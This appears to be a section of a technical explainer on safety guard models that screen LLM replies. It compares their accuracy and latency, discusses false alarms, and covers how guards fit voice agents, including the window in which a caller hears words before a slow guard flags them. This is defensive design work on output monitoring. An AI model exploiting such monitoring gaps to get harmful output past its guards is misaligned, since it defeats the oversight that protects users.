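Waiting for a guard to reason adds little accuracy when it checks replies. In Na's tests, ResponseGuard had an F1 score of 77.3 for detecting harmful replies, and the reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL, scored 76.6. When Na had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed in 2.5% of text cases. The reasoning guard did better on prompts (78.7 against 75.9), mainly on those with images. Na built one of the two guards but published the code and models, so others can check the comparison.

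A service could still use a slow guard for the few cases where a fast one is unsure. If ResponseGuard checked every block and passed a share f to the slow guard, the average delay would be 0.068 + f · 10.12 s, which stays below 0.61 s if f is under about 5%. Na found that setting aside the least certain half of cases cut ResponseGuard's error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%, but passing on half of the blocks would raise the average delay to about 5 s. Users whose blocks went to the slow guard would wait more than ten seconds, however low the average.

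ResponseGuard's main weakness is false alarms, not speed. When Na ran it after every sentence, it stopped 95.0% of harmful replies before the end, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. With DiffusionGemma, rewriting and rechecking a block after a false alarm takes about 0.28 s. If 28.5% of harmless replies needed one rewrite, this would add an average of only 0.08 s per harmless reply. False alarms do more harm when the service refuses to answer instead of rewriting.

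DiffusionGemma might itself serve as a fast guard. An example server documented by vLLM puts an answer template on a 64-token canvas, fills only the answer slots with noise and reads the probabilities there after one denoising step. It can answer yes-or-no questions with a confidence value, so a service could ask it whether a finished block is harmful. One pass over a full canvas takes about 14 ms, plus the time to encode the text. Its accuracy at this task is unknown.

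### Voice agents

A voice agent turns the model's text into speech, usually on a phone call. A chat service that detects harm too late can blank the screen, but a voice agent can only stop talking, because the caller has already heard the words. The asynchronous checks that some cloud providers offer are therefore a poor fit, and at least the opening of each reply has to pass the guard before the agent speaks.

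On a phone call, the caller hears the time a guard takes to check a response as silence. Inception says that Mercury Voice, its diffusion model for phone agents, delivers its first token in under 170 ms. OpenCall, a company that uses Mercury to answer calls, reports a median response time of about 170 ms, down from about 400 ms with its previous system. These figures come from Inception's announcement, which doesn't mention a guard.

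Adding the measured guard delays to 170 ms gives the following waits:

- SentGuard: 206 ms
- ResponseGuard: 238 ms
- GuardReasoner-VL: 10.3 s.

A fast guard thus lengthens the silence by 21% to 40%, but the total stays below OpenCall's previous 400 ms. This assumes that the first text Mercury Voice delivers is final and long enough to judge. A word or two would give the guard little information, and waiting for a complete clause would take longer than 170 ms.

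After the opening, the guard has plenty of time because speech is slow. At 150 words per minute and three quarters of a word per token, a 256-token block takes about 77 s to say aloud. The model can write the next block and any guard can check it while the agent is still speaking. Even GuardReasoner-VL would finish with more than a minute to spare.

The service can also check the same block twice, using a fast guard to approve it before the agent starts speaking and a slower guard to examine it during the speech. If the slower guard flags the block after 10 s, the caller has heard about 25 words, and the service can cut off the rest as long as it controls the playback.

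But most phone replies are much shorter than 256 tokens. A 30-token answer takes about 9 s to speak, so the agent would finish before the slow guard returned a result. Such an answer also gains nothing from DiffusionGemma's speed. Gemma 4 would write it in 0.10 s, while DiffusionGemma would need about 0.23 s for a full canvas, or somewhat less if the mostly empty canvas settled early. A diffusion model for voice therefore needs short blocks or very few steps. Inception doesn't disclose how Mercury Voice reaches its 170 ms.

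A service can also hide the delay. It can check the caller's question while the model writes the answer, and it can play a fixed phrase such as "One moment, please" during a slow check. The phrase needs no screening, and playing it takes longer than running any of the one-pass guards.

All of this assumes that the model writes text and separate software reads it aloud. Some models generate speech directly, and a text guard can check their output only if the service transcribes it first. Yu and colleagues leave audio to future work, noting that harmful content in speech can unfold continuously, without the sentence boundaries that SentGuard uses to time its checks.
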